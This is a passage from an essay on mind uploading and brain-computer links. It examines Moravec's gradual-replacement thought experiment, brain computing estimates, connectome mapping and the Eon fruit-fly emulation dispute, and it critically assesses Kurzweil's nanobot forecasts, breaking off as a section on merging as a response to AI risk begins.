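Other researchers do credit particular works. The neuroscientist Tedd Roberts wrote in 2013, in *On the Road to the Brainships*, that he had entered the field thirty years earlier hoping to work on bionics as Caidin imagined it, but found that bionics of that kind did not exist as a field. This is an overstatement, since Karl Frank's laboratory had been working towards brain-controlled limbs since 1968. MIT Media Lab's *Hallucinations on demand, artificial reefs, how science fiction is inspiring innovation* describes a doctoral thesis on producing hallucinations with magnetic fields, an idea taken from a device in Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric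 Sheep?* that lets people dial a mood.

Laboratory research has also influenced fiction. Pedler was responding to real surgery, and according to Roberts, Jack Steele coined "bionic" in the 1950s, well before Caidin's novel. So when a device resembles an earlier story, both may have come from the same research.

In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues argue that fiction guides research, and they regard science fiction as a key source of inspiration for computing. They searched 5,812 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction for references to it. Only 83 contained the term "science fiction" or a variant, and 31 of those used it trivially, for example as a film genre. The remaining 52 are less than 1 per cent of the total, though mentions became more common after 2013. Some of these papers describe practical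 uses, such as taking hand gestures from films because film-makers need movements that an audience will understand at once.

This count is a poor measure of influence. The search would have missed a paper that discussed *Neuromancer* without calling it science fiction, and it counted papers that mentioned a film only to enliven their introductions. Vinge told Salon he thought technologists had absorbed the genre's habit of building scenarios, and the search could not detect that kind of influence. The statements of people like Roberts are better evidence for individual cases, but they don't show whether someone else would have done the same work without the novel.

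Attiah and Farah (2014) argue in *Minds, motherboards, and money* that fiction has done harm, because vivid images of cyborgs and mind control provoke either disgust or blind faith and draw attention away from duller questions that need answers now. These include who decides which patients a trial will help, whether companies will develop implants only for profitable conditions, and who owns the results when publicly funded scientists work with a manufacturer. Attiah and Farah did not measure how much attention fiction diverts from these questions. Roberts conceded that the best retinal implants in 2013 were not the bionic eye people might have expected. They gave patients about 100 points of light, enough to read slowly, one letter at a time.

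The complaint fits some stories better than others. Viewers who know brain implants mainly from the Borg may worry about losing their individuality long before any device could threaten it. But Tiptree's story is about a poor and desperate volunteer whose implant belongs to a company, which is close to the questions about money and ownership that Attiah and Farah want people to ask.

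## Moving minds into machines

A brain link works only while the brain is alive. Mind transfer, also called uploading, would have a machine take over everything the brain does, so that the person could carry on without a brain. In 1929 Bernal imagined synthetic apparatus replacing brain cells, but the best-known version of the idea comes from *Mind Children* (1988), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec.

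Moravec expected machines to overtake people, and he disliked the thought of spending a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) wanted to move the mind out of the brain because he thought two lesser remedies were inadequate. Genetic engineers might improve the brain, but its neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. Surgeons might put the brain in a robot body, but its intelligence would still be limited.

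### The robot surgeon

In Moravec's thought experiment, the patient lies awake in an operating theatre, next to a computer that could run a human mind but has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. It then repeats the same steps for each layer of tissue:

1. The hand scans the layer, recording its chemistry and the pulses that pass between its neurons.
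2. The surgeon writes a program to behave as the layer does, and runs it on copies of the signals that the layer is receiving.
3. Surgeon and patient compare the program's output with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match.
4. The patient presses a button, and electrodes in the hand replace the layer's output with the program's. If the patient feels no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent.
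5. The layer still reacts to signals, but its output no longer has any effect. The surgeon cuts it away and moves down to the next one.

Eventually the skull is empty, but the patient has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon lifts out its hand and the body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens their eyes in an artificial body.

The conclusion that the patient has survived depends on three premises:

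- Function is enough for a mind, so anything that does what the brain does will also think and feel.
- The surgeon can check the simulation locally, by comparing each piece with the tissue it will replace.
- Gradual replacement preserves the person.

The philosopher John Searle denied that function is enough. In his view, a computer that perfectly simulated a brain could control a robot just as a person would, but it would have no awareness, pain or understanding. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, complained that Moravec had not addressed this view. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, rejected it. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) replied that such arguments assume what they set out to prove, a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. No measurement could show whether Searle's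 machine is aware, which supports Minsky's complaint but does not prove Searle wrong. The patient's testimony would not help, because a program that matched the tissue would report feeling fine whether or not it was aware.

Penrose believed that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no ordinary computer can simulate. If he was right, the surgeon could at least discover it, because the program would fail to match the tissue.

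Penrose also attacked the test button, arguing that many parts of the brain act so subtly that a patient might not notice when one stopped working. As the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the person would remain to notice anything, and awareness might disappear without the patient reporting a change. A defender of Moravec can answer that the surgeon also compares signals, so a program that did nothing would show up on the screen whatever the patient felt. However, the comparison covers only the signals that arrive during the operation. A program that reacts correctly then might still go wrong when its owner is hungry, grieving or learning a language. To rule this out, the surgeon would need to know how the tissue behaves in conditions that did not arise during the operation.

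The claim that gradual replacement preserves the person is harder to defend if the program can be copied. Suppose two robot bodies each receive a copy. Both remember the operation and claim to be the patient, but by evening one is in Paris and the other is asleep at home, so they are two people. Neither has a better claim to be the original. The surgeon could also have written the whole program without removing any tissue. The patient would then have got up from the table and met the copy, and might well have refused to let anyone destroy the original brain. According to this objection, gradual replacement is a form of copying that looks like survival only because the original brain is destroyed in the process.

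The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone continues our memories, intentions and character, and that having two such successors need not be as bad as having none. Moravec was also untroubled by copies. He suggested keeping a recording of the mind on tape, so that after a fatal accident a blank computer could produce "another you minus your experiences since the copy". Parfit's view is consistent, but it implies that the person in the accident should regard a stranger waking up with their memories as about as good as waking up themselves. No experiment could settle whether they should, because the copy would behave the same way in either case.

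### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec also estimated how powerful the computer beside the operating table would have to be. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work was worth:

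1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He reached this figure by multiplying an estimate for the retina, 10⁹ instructions per second, by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. The result depends heavily on the choice of ratio. The retina's neurons are unusually small, so scaling by number of neurons instead of volume would give a lower figure.

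| Ratio of brain to retina | Factor | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Moravec's compromise of 1989 | 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Volume, as he used it in 1998 | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |

Penrose thought that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do to give such extrapolations much weight. Moravec offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check. It had roughly equalled Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured it, so a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

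Even a large error would not have changed his dates much. In 1998 he estimated that computer performance was doubling every year, and at that rate an error of a factor of 100 would have moved them by less than seven years.

In 1989 Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations a second in a little over twenty years. Supercomputers reached that speed sooner. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, written while IBM's Roadrunner of 2008 was still being designed, puts a $30 million Blue Gene machine above 10¹⁴. In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, that performs roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. Although these operations are not quite the instructions Moravec counted, his forecast was remarkably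 good.

His forecast for memory has been less accurate. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which comes to 100 terabytes. The card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that.

The estimate was also for a different task from the surgeon's. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that efficient programs would instead imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such programs might be enough for an artificial intelligence of human ability, but the surgeon has to reproduce one particular person's brain tissue.

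*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second for each neuron. The total is around 10¹⁴ operations a second, the figure Moravec gave for a human brain. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷, hundreds or thousands of times his estimate. A single advanced chip is now fast enough for the mouse brain, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes.

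### Minsky's replacement parts

Minsky came to mind transfer through the problem of ageing. Better health care had raised the average lifespan in developed countries from about 50 in 1900 to 75, but the maximum was still around 115. He thought the body makes too many kinds of random error to repair them all, so doctors would instead replace each part as it failed. He expected them to succeed with hearts, muscles and digestive systems, which he regarded as pumps, motors and chemical reactors.

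Minsky proposed changing the brain in stages, because replacing it all at once would destroy the knowledge and processes that make the patient who they are. Surgeons might first patch worn regions with cultured cells, which the rest of the brain could retrain. Engineers would then add new abilities, perhaps through millions of electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Eventually they would replace every part, so this link to the brain would be a stage on the way to mind transfer.

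Minsky argued that engineers would not have to copy every detail, because each system in the body has evolved to tolerate variation in the smaller systems it depends on. A replacement would need only to have the right effects on the other parts. This is a good reason to think some details are dispensable, but it does not identify which ones. Zanichelli and colleagues still list that question as unresolved, with the brain's non-neuronal cells and slower chemical signals among the details that might matter.

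It is also unclear how much information a transfer would have to preserve. Minsky cited a review by Thomas Landauer, who found that people in memory experiments never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, someone learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Moravec's estimate of 100 terabytes is about 250,000 times as much. Landauer measured what people could show they remembered, whereas Moravec counted the places where the brain might store information. A copy limited to Landauer's three billion bits might pass every memory test but lack skills such as skiing, for which Minsky conceded that nobody had a well-founded estimate.

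### Survival or succession

Minsky called the intelligent machines of the future our "mind-children", a phrase he took from Moravec. His answer to whether robots would inherit the earth was "Yes, but they will be our children." He thought it made little sense to divide the future into "us" and "them".

But people who have engineers replace their brains part by part hope to survive the process, while parents can be content with what their children do after the parents die. Moravec wanted both survival and successors. In an interview with Platt, in *Superhumanism*, he expected robots to match people by 2040 and then displace them as the dominant form of life. This didn't worry him, and he asked whether anyone really wanted more millennia of the same human soap opera.

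The Extropians cared more about personal survival. The philosopher Max More helped start their movement in California in the late 1980s and named it after "extropy", a term meant as the opposite of entropy. They wanted to live indefinitely and remake themselves without limits. Some arranged for companies to freeze their bodies or heads after death, in the hope that later technology would revive or upload them. Moravec spoke at their first conference in 1994, and enthusiasts named the uploading operation after him. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a surgeon using a manipulator that branches into billions of fingers fine enough to peel away single cells.

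In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give the movement a more academic form. Its *Journal of Transhumanism* published Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in its first volume. The association's declaration supported both people's right to extend their own abilities and the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones. Members could therefore accept the declaration and still disagree about whether a future with no surviving humans would be a success.

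For robots to be worthy heirs of humanity, it may be enough that machines can have minds. An Extropian who hopes to wake up in a computer also needs the copy to be accurate and to be the same person. If Searle is right, however, both hopes fail. Penrose warned that conscious beings would then have surrendered the planet to "insentient robots".

Even in Moravec's account, the person moved into a machine gradually disappears into a common stock of memories. He expected that people, once their minds were programs, would merge memories with their own copies and with each other, and swap their talents for better ones. In the long run they would "remember mostly other people's experiences".

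### From the 2008 roadmap to the fly

In 2008 Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the version of mind transfer that recreates a scanned brain in software. They distinguished a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues have adopted this distinction. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

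The laboratory method, unlike Moravec's operation, destroys the brain before anyone runs a model of it. This affects the argument for survival, because nobody can compare the model with the brain piece by piece, and the brain is not replaced gradually. Researchers record what they can from a living animal, then kill it, preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph the slices under microscopes, and software traces the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

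| Animal | What researchers have mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | The whole nervous system of 302 neurons, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brains, the first with 139,255 neurons |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked |

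The latest of these maps covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), gives its size as about 166,700 neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real cost today would be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images of one human brain would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

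A connectome also leaves out much of what a model needs. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain, but they have never captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, and they are usually too slow to catch single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will be able to map ever larger brains but not record from all their cells. Missing data is now a bigger obstacle than the computing power that Moravec tried to estimate.

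In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the first connectome of an adult fly brain. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. Even with these simplifications, the model predicted which neurons would respond to a taste or a touch and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring carries much of the information behind simple behaviour, at least in flies, whose brains vary little from one individual to the next.

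In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu also worked, connected his model to a virtual fly body, and the company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's own more modest description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), sets out a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in the model, the activity spreads, and a few chosen output neurons make the body walk, turn, groom or feed. The team set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones.

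The body already had controllers for walking and grooming. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal published two weeks later, points out that a short script could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if it was dusty, feed if it tasted sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the same criticism and argues that testing an emulation requires comparing activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly. Moravec's surgeon made this kind of comparison for every layer. Eon's chief executive replied that uploading has degrees, but by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

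The male fly's map includes the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's fly lacked this cord, and Mineault thinks including it could greatly improve such simulations. The first popular results were videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

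Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very unlikely, since the next mapping projects aim to cover only 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse's brain.

Someone who hopes to survive by uploading needs more than a model of a typical human brain. Carboncopies asks whether an upload preserves a particular individual's memories, which Shiu's model of the fly brain was not designed to do. If the mapped fly had learned to avoid a smell, and this had changed the strength of its synapses but not their number, the model would not have captured that memory.

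## Nanobots that link the brain to the cloud

Researchers can currently map a mammal's brain synapse by synapse only after the animal is dead. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and later joined Google, expects robots the size of blood cells to map living brains in this detail from the inside. These "nanobots" would also stay in the brain and connect it wirelessly to remote computers in the cloud, so a person could think partly with neurons and partly with those computers.

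### The dates

Kurzweil has attached dates to this idea since 1999, when his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted high-bandwidth connections to the brain by 2029. In *The Web Within Us*, an essay for a business magazine that same year, he expected implants to plug healthy people into the Web in the 2020s and nanobots to become feasible by 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he settled on his main forecast, that the Singularity would come in 2045. He repeated the 2030s date for the brain link in talks and interviews throughout the 2010s, including one reported in The Irish Times article *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*. The latest version appears in his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

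| Stated in | Link to the brain | Completion of the merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Implants for healthy people in the 2020s; nanobots feasible by 2030 | No clear distinction between people and computers by 2099 |
| 2005 | Nanotechnology mature in the 2020s; the machine part of human intelligence larger than the biological part in the 2030s | 2045 |
| 2010s | Nanobots connect the brain to the cloud in the 2030s | 2045 |
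| 2024 | The upper levels of the neocortex connect to the cloud in the 2030s | 2045 |

Kurzweil moved the end date half a century earlier between 1999 and 2005 and has kept it since, most recently reaffirming it in a June 2024 interview with Science Friday. His start date has slipped. In the 1999 essay, he predicted that healthy people would use implants for memory and reasoning in the 2020s, but in the 2024 book he puts the direct extension of thinking in the 2030s.

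The gain Kurzweil predicts has varied much more than the dates. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, he said that an external neocortex could more than triple the number of modules available to a brain. In his 2024 book, he predicts that the machine part of the mind will already have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link arrives, and that minds will grow "many millions-fold" by 2045.

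### Through the capillaries

Kurzweil has said less about how the link would work. After his 2015 keynote in New York, Silicon UK complained that he had not described how the nanobots would get into the brain or connect to the internet. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of his 2024 book, calls the means of delivery "yet-to-be-invented".

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) offers the most detailed design. Amara Angelica worked for Kurzweil's company, and he thanks her in his 2024 book for her help with it, so the paper is not independent support for his views. It says the technology might exist within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049, which overlaps with Kurzweil's forecast of the 2030s by only one year. Nuno Martins, the lead author, was more cautious in a press release that Medical Xpress published as *A future 'human brain/cloud interface'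 will give people instant access* (2019), saying that an "internet of thoughts" could become a reality before the end of the century.

In the design, medical staff inject the robots into the blood, which carries them to the brain's capillaries. The capillaries are about 40 micrometres apart, so every neuron is close to one. The robots then have to cross the blood-brain barrier, the layer of tightly joined cells that lines the capillaries and keeps out about 98 per cent of small molecules. Martins and colleagues suggest that the robots could look for natural gaps in the barrier or squeeze between its cells, as white blood cells do when they move towards an injury.

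Experimenters have come closest to this step by using real white blood cells. In 2025 a group led by Deblina Sarkar at MIT attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to white blood cells called monocytes and injected them into the veins of mice. Monocytes gather where tissue is inflamed, so the researchers first caused inflammation at one place in the brain. The cells carried the devices across the blood-brain barrier and settled at the inflamed site. The researchers then powered the devices by shining near-infrared light from outside the body, and the devices stimulated neurons with an accuracy of about 30 micrometres.

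This is a real advance, because the mice received an implant without surgery. But the cells went to the inflammation, and a healthy person has no such signal to guide a device to the parts of the brain used for reasoning. At the human brain's average density, a sphere with a radius of 30 micrometres would contain some 20,000 synapses, whereas Martins and colleagues want to address each synapse individually.

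Another approach uses magnetoelectric particles, which have a core that changes shape in a magnetic field and a shell that turns the strain into an electric field. In 2015 a group in Florida injected particles about 30 nanometres wide into the veins of mice, drew them into the brain with a magnet, and altered the animals' brain waves with an alternating magnetic field. The particles have no circuits, send nothing back and do not target particular neurons. Delivery is also inefficient. According to figures cited by Martins and colleagues, at least 90 per cent of nanoparticles injected into a vein end up in other tissues instead of the brain.

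### A robot for every synapse

Once across the barrier, the robots would take up permanent positions. An "endoneurobot" would sit inside each neuron at the start of the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's impulses to other cells. A "gliabot" would sit in each glial cell, a type of supporting cell in the brain, and help relay data. A "synaptobot" would monitor each synapse. A trillion transport robots would deliver the synaptobots in loads of 24, making about ten trips each.

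| Component | Number | Volume of each | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobots | 86 billion | 10 cubic micrometres | 0.9 cm³ |
| Gliabots | 85 billion | 10 cubic micrometres | 0.8 cm³ |
| Synaptobots | 242 trillion | 0.5 cubic micrometres | 121 cm³ |
| Optical fibres to collect the data | – | – | 30 cm³ |

Martins and colleagues take 10 per cent of an organ's volume as the upper limit for safe intrusion, and calculate that the synaptobots would displace about 9 per cent of the brain. They leave the fibres out of that figure. Everything in the table adds up to about 153 cubic centimetres, or 11 per cent of a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres, which exceeds their limit. The design fits easily only if each synaptobot can monitor ten synapses, a case they also consider, in which the synaptobots would take up 12 cubic centimetres.

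The robots may also be too wide for some axons. A spherical robot with a volume of half a cubic micrometre would be almost one micrometre across, but the axons that join the brain's two halves have an average diameter of 0.73 micrometres. Martins and colleagues expect only a small percentage of synaptobots to have trouble, but the robots would have to be long and thin for that to be true. Even then, a robot would fill much of a narrow axon, which the cell uses to transport its own supplies. To avoid damage, the robots would travel at no more than a micrometre a second, so a journey of ten centimetres would take at least about 28 hours.

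Nobody has shown a device travelling through a living brain to a chosen neuron, entering it and staying there. The robots do not exist, and the paper's pictures of them do not represent the actual designs, according to the captions.

### Reading and writing

Each robot would detect impulses with cube-shaped transistors about 15 nanometres wide. Researchers have already used a transistor on the tip of a bent silicon wire to record impulses from inside a cell, but the wire led to equipment outside the cell.

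"Neural dust" is the nearest thing to a free-floating sensor. Its designers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed scattering thousands of sensors, each 10 to 100 micrometres wide, through the brain. Ultrasound makes a crystal in each sensor vibrate, which generates power. The voltage of nearby neurons changes the current through the crystal, and this alters the echo that a receiver under the skull detects. The designers chose ultrasound because it can deliver more than ten million times as much power as radio waves to a sensor this small.

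The Berkeley group tested the idea in rats in 2016 with a sensor about three millimetres long and one millimetre wide. Surgeons placed it on a nerve and a muscle in the leg, and it recorded from both without wires or a battery. But it had more than 200 million times the volume of an endoneurobot, and the test did not involve the brain.

Stimulation would allow the most dramatic uses. In Kurzweil's 1999 essay, nanobots create virtual reality by blocking signals from the senses and replacing them with artificial ones. They also intercept the brain's commands to the muscles, so that a virtual limb moves instead of the real one. Kurzweil recognized that anyone who controlled such robots could control their host, and that a government or an extremist group might put them in the water supply. He proposed "patrol nanobots" to hunt for intruders, as antivirus software does. A patrol robot would need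 the same access to the brain as the intruder, so its owner would have to trust whoever updated it.

The MIT devices and the magnetoelectric particles show that very small objects can stimulate neurons in mice. Neither has produced an artificial sight or sound, and neither can record. No experiment has combined recording and stimulation in a device that reached the brain through the blood.

### Data and heat

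Martins and colleagues estimate how much information the synaptobots would collect from one brain:

242 trillion synapses × about 18 impulses a second × about 13 bits ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second

The internal fibres could in theory carry this, since they are designed to carry 10¹⁸ bits a second. The next stage is harder, because transmitters around the brain would have to send 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second to a supercomputer. That is the capacity of about 350 transatlantic cables like the one Facebook and Microsoft own. The wireless link on Columbia's brain chip would need to be about 500 million times faster to send that much data.

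Martins and colleagues accept that the connection to the cloud would be the ultimate bottleneck. They propose selecting only the data relevant to what the user is doing, such as seeing or listening. This makes the link more plausible, but it weakens the case for putting a robot at every synapse.

The paper lists heat among the design constraints but doesn't say how much the robots would release. Its other figures allow a rough estimate. Each synaptobot would carry a processor capable of about 100 million operations a second, so together they could perform 2.4 × 10²² operations a second. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If every operation erased one bit, the processors would release at least 72 watts at full speed, several times the 15 to 25 watts the brain gives off.

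They would not need to run at full speed. If they performed one operation for each bit they reported, the physical minimum power would be less than a thousandth of a watt. But an efficient modern chip performs about a trillion operations per joule, and at that rate even this light load would produce 55 kilowatts of heat. To reduce that to two watts, about a tenth of what the brain produces, engineers would have to make computing about 27,000 times more efficient. The design does not break a law of physics, but it is far beyond any existing electronics.

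### The added cortex

Kurzweil wants to link the brain to the cloud to enlarge the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which handles much of perception, language and reasoning. He sees the neocortex as a hierarchy of similar modules that runs from simple patterns at the bottom to abstract ideas at the top. He expects extra layers in the cloud to make more abstract thought possible, much as he thinks the growth of the neocortex did for our ancestors two million years ago. The added layers would also run millions of times faster than neurons. *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* quotes him as expecting an emotional benefit as well: "We're going to be funnier. We're going to be sexier."

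No experiment has come close to this step. Martins and colleagues describe BrainNet, a system in which two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a block should be rotated. A computer read their decisions from scalp electrodes and sent them over the internet to a third person, who could not see the game. A magnetic coil over the back of this person's head delivered each decision. Five groups of three got the answer right 81 per cent of the time. The receiver got only one yes-or-no answer at a time from each sender, and the system did not enhance the receiver's own thinking.

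An added layer would need to learn what the activity of one person's neurons means, and the brain would have to learn to use the signals that came back. Fetz's monkeys learned to control a single neuron, which is an encouraging precedent, but nobody knows what training would teach a brain to use an outside layer for abstract ideas. The computers would probably also have to be nearby. A signal takes about 90 milliseconds to go from New York to London and back, and a neuron firing 100 times a second would send nine impulses in that time.

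### Nanorobots and physics

Martins and colleagues would build the robots from diamond-like carbon, in a "nanofactory" that assembles products molecule by molecule. Robert Freitas, one of the paper's authors, leads a project to build such a factory, but nobody has succeeded. Richard Jones, a British physicist and the author of *Soft Machines* (2004), doubts that tiny diamond-like gears and bearings would work as their designers hope. Atoms at the surface of such small parts may rearrange themselves, and heat would make the parts shake and rub together.

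The body is also a difficult environment for a machine this small. At this scale water is as hard to move through as syrup is for us, surfaces stick together, and proteins in the blood quickly coat anything foreign. Water molecules also push small objects around at random. A sphere one micrometre wide drifts roughly a micrometre in a second, about as far as a synaptobot could travel under its own power in that time.

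Cells work under the same conditions, so these problems cannot rule out every kind of small machine. Steady propulsion also matters more over a long journey, because random drift tends to cancel out. Jones accepts that biology proves nanoscale machinery possible, but says biological machines are soft and flexible and use the random motion that would disrupt a rigid one. He therefore expects successful devices to resemble living things much more than miniature submarines. The MIT experiment supports his view, because living cells carried the electronics.

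Kurzweil's general answer to sceptics is that they expect linear progress while technology grows exponentially. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which gives a thousandfold increase in ten years and a billionfold increase in thirty. He admitted that nobody can predict whether a particular project will succeed, but he argued that overall progress is predictable, just as the pressure and temperature of a gas follow reliable laws even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

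The comparison works for the price of computing, because thousands of companies contribute to it and if one design fails, another can replace it. It could also apply to the heat problem, because a factor of 27,000 is only about 15 doublings. It does not fit nanobots that enter the brain, which depend on solving several specific problems, such as crossing the blood-brain barrier and finding the right neuron. Failure at any stage would stop the whole scheme, and Kurzweil himself says that nobody can predict whether a specific project will succeed. Faster computers would help with the design, but they would not show how an immune system will react to 242 trillion foreign objects over twenty years.

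### Kurzweil's record on computing and medicine

The brain link combines computing with medicine, and Kurzweil's forecasts have been much better for computing. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* lists predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He was right, if we count graphics chips, that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second, and largely right that wireless links would replace cables. He was wrong that people would create most text by speaking and that most routine purchases would involve a virtual personality.

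In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around the end of the decade, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that speed by 2020. The graphics card that came close to Moravec's forecast in 2025 gave about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000, a 200th of the speed he expected. If we count the very low-precision operations these cards use for AI, the shortfall is less than a factor of ten.

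Kurzweil's own figures show the trend has been slower than he said. According to the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. Doubling every year for 18 years would have given a factor of 262,000. The real doubling time works out at 16 months, the figure he now uses. In 1999 he claimed that the rate of growth was increasing.

His best forecast may be the one about AI. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse by text so well that judges take it for a person. Many experts once considered that date far too early, but by 2024, he said, most people expected it to happen sooner.

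Kurzweil's medical forecasts have gone badly. In 2005 he predicted that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, when doctors could overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. Some of the tools he described have arrived, including drugs that silence particular genes, but heart disease and cancer remain the leading causes of death in the United States. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 2009 he claimed technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, and that this does not seem to have happened. He now expects "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy every year, by about 2029. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) counts this among the most epic claims in his new book. American life expectancy rose by less than two years between 2005 and 2024.

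According to the 2024 book, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent. This 33,000-fold improvement is as fast as any in computing, but health has not improved comparably. Sequencing a genome involves processing information. To cure a disease, researchers also have to find out what a treatment does to people over months or years, and more computing power does little to shorten that time.

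Kurzweil's forecasting record therefore supports the cloud half of his scheme, but the nanobots depend on the kind of progress he has repeatedly overestimated. Martins and colleagues expect the robots to go through laboratory tests, animal studies and human trials, like any other medical technology. Two of the intermediate steps are also late. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but the best working whole-brain models are of flies. He also expected mature nanotechnology in the 2020s, with table-top machines that could make almost anything from cheap raw materials, but no such machine exists.

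The forecast for the brain link has not failed, because the 2030s have not begun. Researchers would have about 13 years, until the end of 2039, to get from stimulating an inflamed spot in a mouse to a safe two-way link with the human neocortex. That looks very unlikely, though a much cruder device that reaches the brain through the blood might be in human trials by then.

Powerful AI could arrive well before any such link. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He was talking about machines, and no one's neocortex had yet been connected to them. That order of events makes it harder to accept Kurzweil's assurance, given to Stephen Hawking in 2001 and repeated in 2024, that AI will extend people rather than compete with them.

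## How merging became an answer to AI risk

Kurzweil gave Hawking that assurance in September 2001, a few days after Hawking had called for brain links as a protection against intelligent computers. This was a new reason for joining people to machines. Licklider had wanted a partnership to speed up intellectual work, and although he expected machines to outdo the brain in the end, he did not suggest that a closer connection would prevent it. By 2017 Elon Musk and Sam Altman were recommending merger mainly as a way for people to survive superhuman AI. The argument has three premises:

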